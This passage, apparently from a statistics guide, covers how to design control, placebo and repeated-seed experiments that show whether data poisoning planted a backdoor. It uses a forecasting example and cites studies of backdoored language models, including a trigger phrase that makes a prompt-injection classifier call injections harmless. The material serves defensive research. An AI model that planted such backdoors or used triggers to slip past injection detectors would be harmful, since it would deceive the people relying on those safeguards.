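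Comparing how the suspect and clean models react to altered readings is less reliable when an attacker has tailored those readings to the suspect. Clean models from other training runs may then react less strongly, so a suspect without a backdoor could look as if it had one.

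## Which control runs separate the poison from the seed?

An experimenter who poisoned the substation data herself can train as many models as her budget allows. She needs several control runs to show that a shift in the forecasts comes from the poison, because no single run rules out all three other explanations: the random seed, the loss of the records she overwrote, and the effect the trigger might have on any model, poisoned or not.

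### Clean, poisoned and placebo runs

She first trains several models on the clean data, say five, each with a new seed. The spread of their forecasts for a given substation and hour shows how much training variation alone can change the forecast. Then she trains five models on the poisoned data, also with new seeds. If all five predict the planted bulge after the trigger and none of the clean models does, the seed is no longer a plausible explanation. If only one poisoned model predicts it, either the poison works unreliably or something else happened in that run.

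The two datasets still differ in more than the poison. If she overwrote 2 percent of the training records with triggers and bulges, the poisoned models had 2 percent fewer genuine records to learn from. If the overwritten records included several of the coldest days, losing them may have been enough to change the forecasts for cold days. A placebo run replaces the same 2 percent with harmless records. If the placebo models' cold-day forecasts change as much as the poisoned models' do, the poison's content is not needed to explain the change.

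Control runs can use different kinds of harmless data, none of which links the trigger to the bulge as the poisoned data does. Genuine records from other days test for the effect of losing data. Triggers followed by the true demand test whether an odd pattern in the history is enough to change the model. Obioma and colleagues ran this control by keeping the triggers and removing the distortions, and the trigger's effect on the trained model was only 0.023. Bulges at random times, without triggers, test whether the model has just learned to predict more bulges.

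A good control differs from the poisoned data only in the poison. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) comes close. In one of its attacks, poisoned training examples teach a language model to mention McDonald's in its answers. The researchers set aside 5,200 of their 52,000 training examples as candidates for poisoning. Candidates they don't poison stay in the training data with their original answers, so every model trains on the same questions and only the answers differ.

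The original answers came from GPT-4 and the poisoned ones from GPT-3.5-turbo, so the poisoned models were also trained on a different model's writing. This can hardly explain a sudden rise in mentions of McDonald's, but it could explain a small change in writing quality. A placebo run could train on answers that GPT-3.5-turbo gave to the same questions without being asked to mention the brand.

Adding poisoned examples instead of replacing clean ones still changes how often the model sees the clean data if the number of training steps is fixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* adds them to 546 clean examples to keep exposure to clean data constant, but training always lasts 200 steps of 16 examples each. With 25 extra examples, the model sees each clean one about 5.6 times instead of 5.9. Adding 25 harmless examples to the control would even this out. The proportions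 can matter, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

If the poisoned data also contains an innocent change, such as a corrected meter, the experimenter should make the same change in the clean and placebo data. She should also train every model the same way. *Poisoning the Genome* uses the original DNA model, with the fine-tuning switched off, as the control in its fine-tuning experiment, so a difference from that control could come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the poison. The result at the lowest poison dose is some evidence against this, because the model fine-tuned at that dose, like the control, never produced the attacker's sequence.

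### Comparing the response to the trigger

The experimenter measures a backdoor by giving a poisoned model and a clean model the same history twice, once with the trigger and once without. The forecasts below, in megawatts, are invented.

| Model | Plain history | Same history with trigger | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 41.6 | 47.6 | 6.0 |
| Clean | 40.0 | 40.4 | 0.4 |

The effect of the backdoor is the difference between the two shifts:

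**D = [poisoned(triggered) − poisoned(plain)] − [clean(triggered) − clean(plain)]**

**D = 6.0 − 0.4 = 5.6 megawatts**

The clean model's shift of 0.4 megawatts is its ordinary reaction to unusual readings. The poisoned model probably reacts similarly, so the formula subtracts this shift. It also subtracts the 1.6 megawatts by which the poisoned model's forecast exceeds the clean model's on the plain history. If the experimenter had compared only the two triggered forecasts, she would have found a difference of 7.2 megawatts and wrongly attributed those 1.6 megawatts to the trigger.

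D removes any constant gap, so it can't detect a poison that raises every forecast by the same amount. To detect that kind of poison, she has to compare the plain forecasts of poisoned, clean and placebo models.

The same subtraction works for attack success rates. In Obioma and colleagues' tests, D is 0.529 for BackTime and −0.022 for TDBA. The negative value means that TDBA's trigger affected clean models slightly more than poisoned ones.

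D still contains training variation, because another clean model might have shifted by 0.9 megawatts or by −0.3. The experimenter therefore measures the shift in every run. Suppose the five clean models shift by −0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 megawatts, and the five poisoned models by 4.9, 5.1, 6.4, 6.4 and 7.2. The averages are again 0.4 and 6.0, and the smallest poisoned shift is more than five times the largest clean one. If the placebo models respond like the clean ones, the link between trigger and bulge is the best remaining explanation.

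### Should clean and poisoned runs share a seed?

Many experimenters give each poisoned run the same seed as a clean run and compare the two. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out when this helps. If the clean and poisoned forecasts both have a standard deviation of σ over seeds, and the correlation between forecasts with the same seed is ρ, then

**standard deviation of one same-seed difference = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))**

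If σ is 1 megawatt and the correlation is 0.9, the difference between a clean and a poisoned forecast has a standard deviation of 0.45 megawatts. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 1.41 megawatts, the same as for runs with unrelated seeds. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 1.73 megawatts, so sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise.

Sharma tested the idea on a simulated economy in which a program learns a tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between matched runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, basic income reduced a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95 percent interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with matched seeds and −0.097 to 0.018 without matching, so only the matched analysis showed a clear reduction. Sharma suggests that the seed steers the program towards one of a few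 tax regimes, and that basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime.

Two runs that share a seed may not stay correlated through long neural network training, because even a tiny change to the weights can matter about as much as a new seed. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), a slightly different input is enough to cause this, and poisoned records change the input.

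Sharing only some of the random choices helps even less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final error of language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five models, but fixing either the starting weights or the data order left most of the variation in place.

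To check whether sharing seeds helps, an experimenter can train several matched pairs, since a single pair can't show a correlation. If the seeds that give high clean forecasts also give high poisoned forecasts, the correlation is positive and matching reduces the noise.

### The shared-seed design in "Poisoning the Genome"

*Poisoning the Genome* controls the data with unusual care. It trains two kinds of DNA model from scratch, Evo 2 with 100 million parameters and GENERator with 800 million. For each kind, it trains one clean model and three poisoned ones, one per trigger, all with the same seed. The training program replaces clean stretches of DNA with poisoned ones at scheduled points, and the clean and poisoned models otherwise train on identical data in the same order. For GENERator, the paper also removes natural copies of the triggers from every model's data, so that the clean model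 has no extra chance to learn what normally follows them.

The design isolates the effect of the swap on that run. It doesn't show that the poison's content caused the whole effect, because any swap changes the weights and may alter the rest of training.

This hardly matters for the main results. After one of the triggers, a short sequence called the CTCF motif, the clean GENERator model gave the attacker's first piece of DNA a probability of about 0.0005, while the poisoned model's median was 0.999. Training variation is very unlikely to explain that difference.

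Another GENERator run happens to work somewhat like a placebo. Its trigger was the TATA box, a sequence found near the start of many genes, and the attacker's sequence was a long repetition of the letter A, as in the CTCF run. The backdoor failed. The probability of the first piece of the attacker's sequence was 0.0021, compared with 0.0014 in the clean model. The trigger ended in one of the most common pieces of DNA in the data, which occurred naturally about 31 million times, against some 27,000 poisoned examples. So training on thousands of such repetitions isn't enough to make a model produce them after a trigger.

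The design is limited when effects are small. The paper compares each poisoned model with its clean counterpart on 50 stretches of ordinary DNA without a trigger. Five of the six comparisons gave p-values between 0.10 and 0.84, and the sixth, the failed TATA-box run, gave 0.0039. If neither model tended to score higher, a difference this consistent would arise about 0.4 percent of the time. That p-value doesn't meet the paper's stricter threshold of 0.001, and one low value is less surprising among six comparisons.

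Even a much lower p-value would show only that these two models differ, not why, because the test covers many stretches of DNA but only two training runs. The poisoned sequences might have slightly changed how the model handles ordinary DNA, or the swap might have changed training in a way that any other swap could have.

A placebo run would be easy to build here. Each poisoned example is a real stretch of DNA, kept out of the clean training data, with one part overwritten by the trigger and the attacker's sequence. The placebo run would insert the same stretches, unaltered, at the same points. Repeating the clean, placebo and poisoned runs with more seeds would show how often a harmless swap produces a difference as large as the one in the TATA-box run.

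More runs would also improve the study's estimates of how much poison an attack needs. With the CTCF trigger, the attack on Evo 2 worked on 80 percent of prompts once poison made up about 0.6 percent of the training examples. With an artificial trigger that is absent from all the genomes in the training data, it took 0.69 percent. Each trigger had only one run, so a gap that small could come from the seed, although the CTCF trigger also needed less poison in GENERator. The lower doses come from earlier points in the same run, when the model had trained for less time, so the effect of dose can't be separated from the effect of training length.

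### The effect on one model and the average effect

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish two questions that a shared-seed comparison can easily confuse. One is how a particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different. The other is how models trained with this recipe would change on average. For an output such as the forecast at one substation,

**effect on one model = output(poisoned data, seed *s*) − output(clean data, seed *s*)**

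**average effect = mean of these differences over many seeds**

Suppose five matched pairs give differences of 1.6, −0.9, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.1 megawatts on ordinary inputs. In the first pair, the swapped records raised the forecast, since the same run without them would have predicted 1.6 megawatts less. But a harmless swap might have moved that model just as far. The five differences average zero, so there is no sign that the poison generally raises forecasts on ordinary inputs.

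Ilyas and Engstrom also show why the average output can't predict a new run exactly. Each run deviates randomly from the average, so even a perfect estimate of the average leaves an error, which they call irreducible. If the starting weights, data order and every other random choice are fixed, the deviation becomes part of the output to be predicted, and the irreducible error is zero.

MAGIC estimates how removing training data would affect one model by working backwards through that model's training steps. To test it, researchers retrained a small image classifier many times, each time leaving out a random 1 percent of the training images. The correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual results was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97.

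The predictions become less accurate when more data is missing. They also require training to be smooth, meaning roughly that a small change in how much an example counts changes the output proportionately. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, but researchers can often modify them to be.

The relevant effect depends on the purpose. A network operator who wants to know whether poisoned records led to one expensive purchase of electricity needs the effect on the model that made the forecast. A researcher who reports that an attack works needs the average effect over seeds, which doesn't show how the attack affected any one model.

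The average can also hide a change in how much the runs differ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on a small artificial dataset and found that removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. An experimenter should look at the result of every run, because an average attack success of 50 percent could mean that the trigger works half the time in every model, or that it always works in half the models and never in the others.

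### A threshold that came from one seed

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows how results from a single seed can mislead. The model sorts prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The poisoned examples teach it to call any prompt harmless if it contains the trigger, a reference to an internet standard ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2").

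In the single-seed runs described earlier, attack success jumped from 1.7 percent at 10 poisoned examples to 100 percent at 25. The lower figure is one prompt out of 60, the same as with no poison. The study then trained 30 more models, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24.

| Poisoned examples | Average attack success | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
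| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 points |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

Attack success rises fairly gradually over this range. The drop at 22 examples is well within the variation between seeds, so there is no reason to think the extra poisoned example weakened the attack. The sweep has no models trained on 11 to 14 poisoned examples, so there could be a sharper rise in that gap.

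The paper attributes the wide variation between 18 and 22 examples to the choice of poisoned examples, some of which may teach the backdoor better than others. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because one seed determined the poisoned examples, the starting weights and the data order in each run. Any of the three could be responsible.

### Why the poisoned examples should vary too

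Other evidence shows that the choice of which examples to poison can matter a great deal. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) planted backdoors in a language model with 8 billion parameters. With the same clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples, attack success ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on which examples the researchers poisoned. An experimenter who trained ten models on one weak set would get a good estimate of that set's success rate, but she would wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that the attack fails in general.

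To separate the effect of the choice of examples from the effect of the rest of the seed, she can train a model for each combination of several poison sets and several training seeds. The attack success rates in this example are invented.

| Poison set | Training seed 1 | Training seed 2 | Training seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 43% |
| C | 71% | 74% | 69% |

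The results differ greatly between poison sets and very little between training seeds, so the choice of examples explains most of the variation. If one seed had controlled both the choice of examples and the training, she might have trained only on set A with seed 1, set B with seed 2 and set C with seed 3. She would have seen results of 92, 50 and 69 percent without being able to tell whether the examples or the training caused the differences.

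In the substation experiment, choosing the poison set means choosing which days receive the trigger and, unless the attacker has a particular target, which substations. Placebo runs involve the same choices. Replacing a different 2 percent of the records in each placebo run prevents one unlucky choice, such as the coldest week of the year, from skewing the whole comparison.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) criticised the tests of two well-known attacks on image classifiers. The tests had used 30 and 50 trials, but always on the same trained models. One mostly tried to make the model mistake aeroplanes for frogs, and the other involved only ships and frogs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the classes at random, the success rates changed greatly. Their own benchmark runs 100 trials for most tests and draws new target images and new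 images to poison for each trial.

Some comparisons of attacks give every attack the same random draws, so that no method benefits from easier targets. *Witches' Brew* (2020) also fixes its seeds to compare methods on the same tasks, usually ten, but encourages later researchers to draw new ones, since a method could look good because it happens to suit those ten. Shared draws are sensible for deciding which of two attacks is stronger, and new draws show whether the result holds more widely.

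*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the split between training and test data, the data order, the augmentation and the starting weights. A poisoning experiment should also vary the poison set. Varying everything at once gives a fair estimate of the overall variation in results, while a grid like the one above shows where that variation comes from.

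Testing with random poison sets measures how well a typical attack works, but a careful attacker may do much better. The selection method in *Pick Your Poison* raised attack success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best earlier methods based on estimated influence. To find the worst case, an experimenter has to search for strong sets as an attacker would.

With a large dose of poison, the seed may make little difference to attack success. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) poisoned 5 percent of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained with five seeds. For three of the four attacks it retrained, both attack success and ordinary accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. Two of the paper's measures of the backdoor's traces still varied by about 17 percent. Repeated runs therefore matter most for attacks that only partly work, and for effects subtler than whether the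 trigger works.

### What each run rules out

The table applies when every run uses the same architecture and training length and the experimenter compares triggered and plain inputs in every model.

| Runs | Explanation they rule out if the effect remains |
|---|---|
| Clean data, several seeds | Ordinary training variation, or a reaction to the trigger that clean models share |
| Poisoned data, several seeds | A fluke in one poisoned run |
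| Placebo: genuine records replace the poisoned ones | Loss of the original records, or a different training path after any swap |
| Placebo: triggers without the target pattern | Mere exposure to the trigger |
| Placebo: target patterns without triggers | A general tendency to predict the pattern |
| Clean and poisoned runs with the same seed | Different starting weights or data order, but not a different path after the swap |
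| Several poison sets, each with several seeds | An unusually strong or weak choice of poisoned examples |
| Clean data with the known innocent change | The innocent change |

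## How large must a difference be, and how many runs does it take to tell?

Control runs rule out an explanation only if the remaining effect is larger than chance would produce. That threshold depends mainly on the number of training runs and much less on the number of forecasts each model makes.

### Many forecasts from one run

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a network experiment that records a million data packets in a single run. All the packets share one seed and one network layout, so the experimenter has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The guide calls it pseudoreplication to treat them as a million independent results. The unit of replication is whatever the experiment draws anew each time, which for training variation is the training run.

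Choosing the wrong unit to count can make a harmless difference look significant. Suppose a clean model's forecast for one substation and one hour has a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts across seeds. This combines an offset that stays the same throughout each run's yearly forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.3 megawatts, and independent hourly variation of 0.4 megawatts (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). Averaging over the 8,760 hours of a year nearly removes the hourly variation but leaves the offset unchanged, so the difference between two clean models' yearly averages has a standard deviation of 0.42 megawatts. Someone who counted every hour as a separate experiment would calculate 0.006 megawatts instead, and a harmless gap of 0.3 megawatts would look like 50 standard errors.

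Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two kinds of variation. For two recipes with *n* runs each, and *k* test inputs drawn separately for each run, the simplest version of their result is

**variance of the difference between the averages = 2 × (σ² + v/k) / n**

Here σ² is the variance between runs and *v* is the variance between inputs within a run. More inputs shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both.

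They also simulated the mistake, comparing two equally good training methods with 95 percent intervals calculated by resampling only the test items. When results varied a lot between seeds, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53 percent of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the calculation still treated the trained models as fixed.

Measurements on language models show the same pattern. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that the variation from retraining a model and the variation from sampling new answers from the same trained model differ by roughly a factor of fifty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a smaller gap. Their 1,000-question test implied an error of ±3.4 points, about half the variation they found between seeds.

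Checkpoints saved during one training run do not count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run. The paper trains many models, but its largest have only two or three seeds in most comparisons, and some comparisons use a single run.

### What the Diebold–Mariano test compares

Forecasters often compare two sets of forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. At each time step, they subtract the loss of one forecast, such as its squared error, from the loss of the other. The test statistic is

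**DM = average loss difference / standard error of that average**

The standard error accounts for correlated errors in neighbouring hours. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the suspect's squared error averages 0.02 higher than a clean model's over a year, with a standard error of 0.005. DM is then 4, which is strong evidence that the suspect's forecasts are less accurate. But two clean models trained with different seeds could easily give a DM of 4 too, because one really is slightly less accurate than the other and a year of data is enough to reveal it. The calculation takes both series of forecasts as given and doesn't account for how either would change after retraining. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2015) makes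 a similar distinction, explaining that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not models.

The test can also miss a poison that moves a forecast from 1 megawatt too low to 1 megawatt too high, because the squared error is the same in both cases. The test suits a narrower question, such as whether the suspect model's forecasts were less accurate last year than those of the model it replaced.

### One suspect against several clean runs

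To judge a single suspect model, an auditor needs to know how far one more clean run could plausibly land from the average of the *m* clean runs she already has. The new run has variance σ² around the recipe's average, and the average of the *m* runs has variance σ²/*m* around it. Because the runs are independent, these variances add, so the difference between the new run and the average of the *m* runs has variance σ²(1 + 1/*m*).

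She doesn't know σ and has to estimate it with *s*, the standard deviation of her clean runs. To allow for the error in that estimate, she replaces the normal distribution's 1.96 with a larger multiplier *t*, from Student's t distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. The limit is

**t × s × √(1 + 1/m)**

If *s* is 0.5 megawatts, the 95 percent limits for ten and for three clean runs are

**10 runs: 2.262 × 0.5 × √1.1 ≈ 1.19 megawatts**

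**3 runs: 4.303 × 0.5 × √1.333 ≈ 2.48 megawatts**

A gap of 1.6 megawatts is outside the limit with ten clean runs but well inside it with three. If the suspect is clean, the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction (the p-value) is 0.014 with ten runs and 0.11 with three.

Neuropsychologists use the same test to compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that dividing the gap by *s* and looking up the result in a normal table gives too many false alarms, because small groups usually underestimate the true spread. At the substation, the 1.6-megawatt gap is 3.2 times *s*, and the normal table gives a p-value of 0.001 however few clean runs there are. An auditor who flagged every gap above 1.96 × *s* would wrongly flag about 23 percent of clean suspects with three clean runs and about 9 percent with ten, instead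 of the intended 5 percent.

The ratio of 3.2 is still useful as an effect size, because it measures how far the suspect lies from the clean runs and doesn't depend on how many there are. The p-value depends on both that distance and how well the auditor knows the clean distribution.

The limit also gives an interval for the effect of the changed data, if runs of the suspect's recipe vary as much as clean runs. With ten clean runs, the interval is 1.6 ± 1.19 megawatts, so the effect of the poison, or of whatever else changed, could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.8 megawatts. A gap inside the limit doesn't rule out poisoning. If the gap were 0.3 megawatts, the interval would run from −0.9 to 1.5, so the effect could still be substantial.

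### When the limit is wrong

The limit assumes that outputs are roughly normally distributed across seeds. Knopov and Shvai checked this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. The median accuracy was about 49 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the worst run was 8 points below the median. In a normal distribution, fewer than one run in a hundred million would fall that far below the median. Three language tasks with 25 runs each showed no clear departure from normality, so the problem depends on the task.

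Occasional bad runs can cause false alarms because a small set of clean runs often contains none. With ten runs, there is a 60 percent chance that none comes from the worst 5 percent of seeds (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The auditor then calculates a small *s*, and a clean suspect that happens to be a bad run looks tampered with.

The clean runs must also vary as much as runs of the suspect's recipe would. Training them on less data to save computation is risky, because *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that the variance between runs can spike at particular training set sizes instead of falling steadily as data is added.

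Finally, the auditor must choose the substation and hour before looking at the gaps. If she applies a 5 percent limit to all 300 substations, about 15 will exceed it on average even if nobody tampered with the model. The 1.6-megawatt gap in the original example came from searching many substations this way, so its limit must be higher than 1.19 megawatts.

### Ranks and permutations

A rank test avoids the assumption of normality. If the suspect is just another clean run, each of the *m* + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest forecast. The chance that the suspect comes out on top is therefore

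**smallest one-sided p-value = 1 / (m + 1)**

With ten clean runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.09, so even the most extreme suspect can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Reaching it takes 19 clean runs, or 39 if the auditor would be equally suspicious of an unusually low forecast. The table shows both methods for one suspect, with *s* at 0.5 megawatts.

| Clean runs | 95% limit, two-sided | Smallest one-sided p-value from ranks |
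|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 MW | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.52 MW | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.19 MW | 0.09 |
| 19 | 1.08 MW | 0.05 |
| 39 | 1.02 MW | 0.025 |

A test based on ranks makes fewer assumptions, but it doesn't measure how far apart the values are. A suspect that is 16 megawatts above the highest clean run gets the same p-value as one that is 0.1 megawatts above it.

A model can score outside the range of its comparison runs for innocent reasons. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 new copies of the language model BERT, trained with different seeds and compared with the original. On most tasks, the original's score fell within the range of the copies. On one benchmark of paired questions, it beat all 25, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time for a single task chosen in advance. But the comparison covered about ten tasks, so one such result is much less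 surprising. The copies were also trained with a slightly different recipe, partly because the exact original training data was no longer available.

The same approach can give much stronger evidence when an experimenter can train several poisoned models. In the earlier example, the trigger shifted the five clean models by −0.3 to 0.9 megawatts and the five poisoned ones by 4.9 to 7.2. If the poison made no difference, all 252 ways of labeling five of the ten models "poisoned" would be equally likely. Only one of them gives that label to the models with the five largest shifts, so the one-sided p-value of this permutation test is 1/252, or 0.004. With four models of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, and with three of each it is 1/20.

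If each poisoned run shares its seed with a clean one, the experimenter should swap labels only within pairs. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, about 0.03. Sharing seeds may reduce the noise, but it also leaves fewer arrangements to compare.

With enough runs, a permutation test can confirm an average difference smaller than the range between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared training recipes across 15 separately trained models and found an average difference of 6.9 points. Two single runs could easily differ by that much, since a new seed had moved one recipe's score by 7.7 points, but a permutation test over all 15 models gave a p-value of 0.0008.

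### How many runs to plan for

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula

**runs per recipe ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²**

Here Δ is the effect to detect, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and 1.28 sets the power at 90 percent. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than their budget allowed.

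At the substation, where σ is 0.5 megawatts, detecting an average effect of 0.5 megawatts takes about 21 clean and 21 poisoned runs. Detecting half that effect takes four times as many. For an effect of 1.6 megawatts, the formula gives about two runs of each kind, which is too few to trust because the formula treats σ as known.

A poor estimate of σ makes the planned number of runs unreliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 runs to about 400.

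When an auditor has only one suspect model, adding clean runs as controls can raise the power of the test only so far. As the *singcar vignette* explains, more controls improve the estimate of the control distribution but do not make it narrower. Suppose a poison raises the forecast by 1 megawatt on average. With ten clean runs, the suspect exceeds the limit about 40 percent of the time. With unlimited clean runs, the limit falls to 0.98 megawatts, but the suspect still exceeds it only about 52 percent of the time, because its own forecast varies by chance as much as before.

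If the auditor has the suspect data, retraining on it is therefore more useful than training more clean models. Comparing one suspect run with nine clean runs gives a limit of 1.22 megawatts. With the same total of ten runs, split into five on the suspect data and five clean, the limit for the difference between the two averages is 0.73 megawatts. The retrained models show the data's average effect, though not necessarily what happened in the original suspect run.

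### Showing that a change makes no difference

Some conclusions, such as that placebo runs behave like clean ones, require evidence that two groups are alike. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough, since a test with very few runs would give that result even if the placebo had a large effect.

Knopov and Shvai recommend equivalence testing. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference she considers unimportant. She then claims equivalence only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This corresponds to two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level, one against each end of the margin.

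Their example compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The score measures how well the model recognises unfamiliar kinds of image, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores differed by 0.006, which is within the 0.01 margin for equivalence. But the 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the allowed range of −0.01 to 0.01. In a simulation with similar variation, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3 percent of the time, even when the methods were identical. Raising that to 80 percent took 12 runs per method.

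By the same method, we would need about 18 placebo runs and 18 clean runs to show that their forecasts agree on average to within 0.5 megawatts, if σ is 0.5 megawatts and the true difference is zero. The five placebo runs in the earlier example can rule out a large effect like the backdoor's 5.6 megawatts, but not a small one.

An experimenter who doesn't know σ can estimate it from a few pilot runs, but the main experiment often ends up too small. Knopov and Shvai tested this on the 1,000 image classifiers, using pilots of five runs per group and aiming for 80 percent power. Two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and the actual power was 60 to 66 percent. When they used a deliberately high variance estimate, the upper end of an 80 percent confidence bound, power rose to between 78 and 80 percent. This increased the typical number of runs calculated per group from 9 to 14 for the wider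 of two margins, and from 24 to 39 for the narrower.

### Resampling both runs and inputs

The test inputs are a sample too. If an experimenter measures a backdoor on 200 days and wants to know how it works on other days, her uncertainty estimate should account for the choice of days. The Multi-Bootstrap, introduced by Sellam and colleagues, accounts for variation from both the training runs and the test inputs.

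Suppose she has five clean and five poisoned models. A computer draws five models from each group at random, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 200 days in the same way and uses the same days for every model. It then calculates the average difference between the groups and repeats the procedure, say, 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form an interval for the effect. If the poison is supposed to raise the forecast, the share of results below zero serves as a one-sided p-value. When clean and poisoned runs share seeds, the computer draws the two runs with the same seed as a pair.

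Sellam and colleagues show why both steps matter. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Both methods trained BERT on text with swapped pronouns, but one started from scratch and the other continued from an existing model. Measured over 60 occupations and 25 seeds for each method, training from scratch lowered bias by 0.06 to 0.07 more than continuing from the existing model.

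| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have suggested a clear improvement for these particular occupations, but the evidence was weak once the calculation also accounted for the choice of occupations.

With two or three runs, the Multi-Bootstrap understates uncertainty because it resamples only those few models. Knopov and Shvai tested a similar method in simulations where most of the variation came from the seed. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 84 percent of the time with two runs per group, and 94 to 95 percent of the time with five to eight. When the models' scores on individual items were more alike, the intervals contained the true value only 73 percent of the time with two runs and 90 percent with five.

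An auditor who cares about one particular substation and hour has no inputs to resample. More generally, when she compares models only on a fixed set of inputs, adding uncertainty about other inputs can make her too cautious. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, all 25 BERT models Knopov and Shvai examined classified the same 82 percent of the items correctly, so their accuracies differed less than the size of the test would suggest. Adding the uncertainty from the choice of test items to the variance between runs would have raised the number of runs needed for an equivalence test from 5 to 20 per group.

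### When the average stays the same

All of these comparisons are between averages, but poison can also make training less predictable. In this invented example, the forecasts are in megawatts and the history contains no trigger.

| Training data | Forecasts from five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.5, 39.8, 40.0, 40.2, 40.5 | 40.0 | 0.38 |
| Poisoned | 37.0, 38.6, 40.0, 41.4, 43.0 | 40.0 | 2.34 |

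A test of the means detects no difference between the groups, but a permutation test can compare their standard deviations instead. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten forecasts into two groups of five, six give the "poisoned" group a standard deviation that exceeds the other group's by at least the observed amount, so the one-sided p-value is 6/252, or 0.024.

Distributional training data attribution, the approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, covers changes like this. They suggest measuring the change by the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which responds to any change in the distribution's shape. Calculating this distance for the forecasts above means pairing the lowest clean forecast with the lowest poisoned one, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The gaps are 2.5, 1.2, 0, 1.2 and 2.5 megawatts. The distance is the square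 root of their average square, which is 1.75 megawatts even though the means are identical.

In a test on handwritten digits, a method identified training examples whose removal would reduce the variance between runs, without retraining a model for every possible removal. These examples were different from the ones that mattered most for the mean. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

Small effects on the distribution still take many runs to see. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this is why methods for tracing influence often seem to fail when researchers remove a single example and retrain. The example's effect may be real but tiny compared with the variation between runs. The effect of a handful of poisoned records may also be too small to see without many runs if they do not create a strong backdoor.

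### Backdoors that take hold only sometimes

A poison may also do nothing in most runs and a great deal in a few. If the backdoor takes hold in a share *q* of runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

**(1 − q)ⁿ**

If a backdoor takes hold in 20 percent of poisoned runs, there is a 33 percent chance that it will appear in none of five runs, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. If the backdoor takes hold in only 5 percent of runs, it takes 59. An experimenter who sees no backdoor in five poisoned runs can say with 95 percent confidence only that it takes hold in less than about 45 percent of them.

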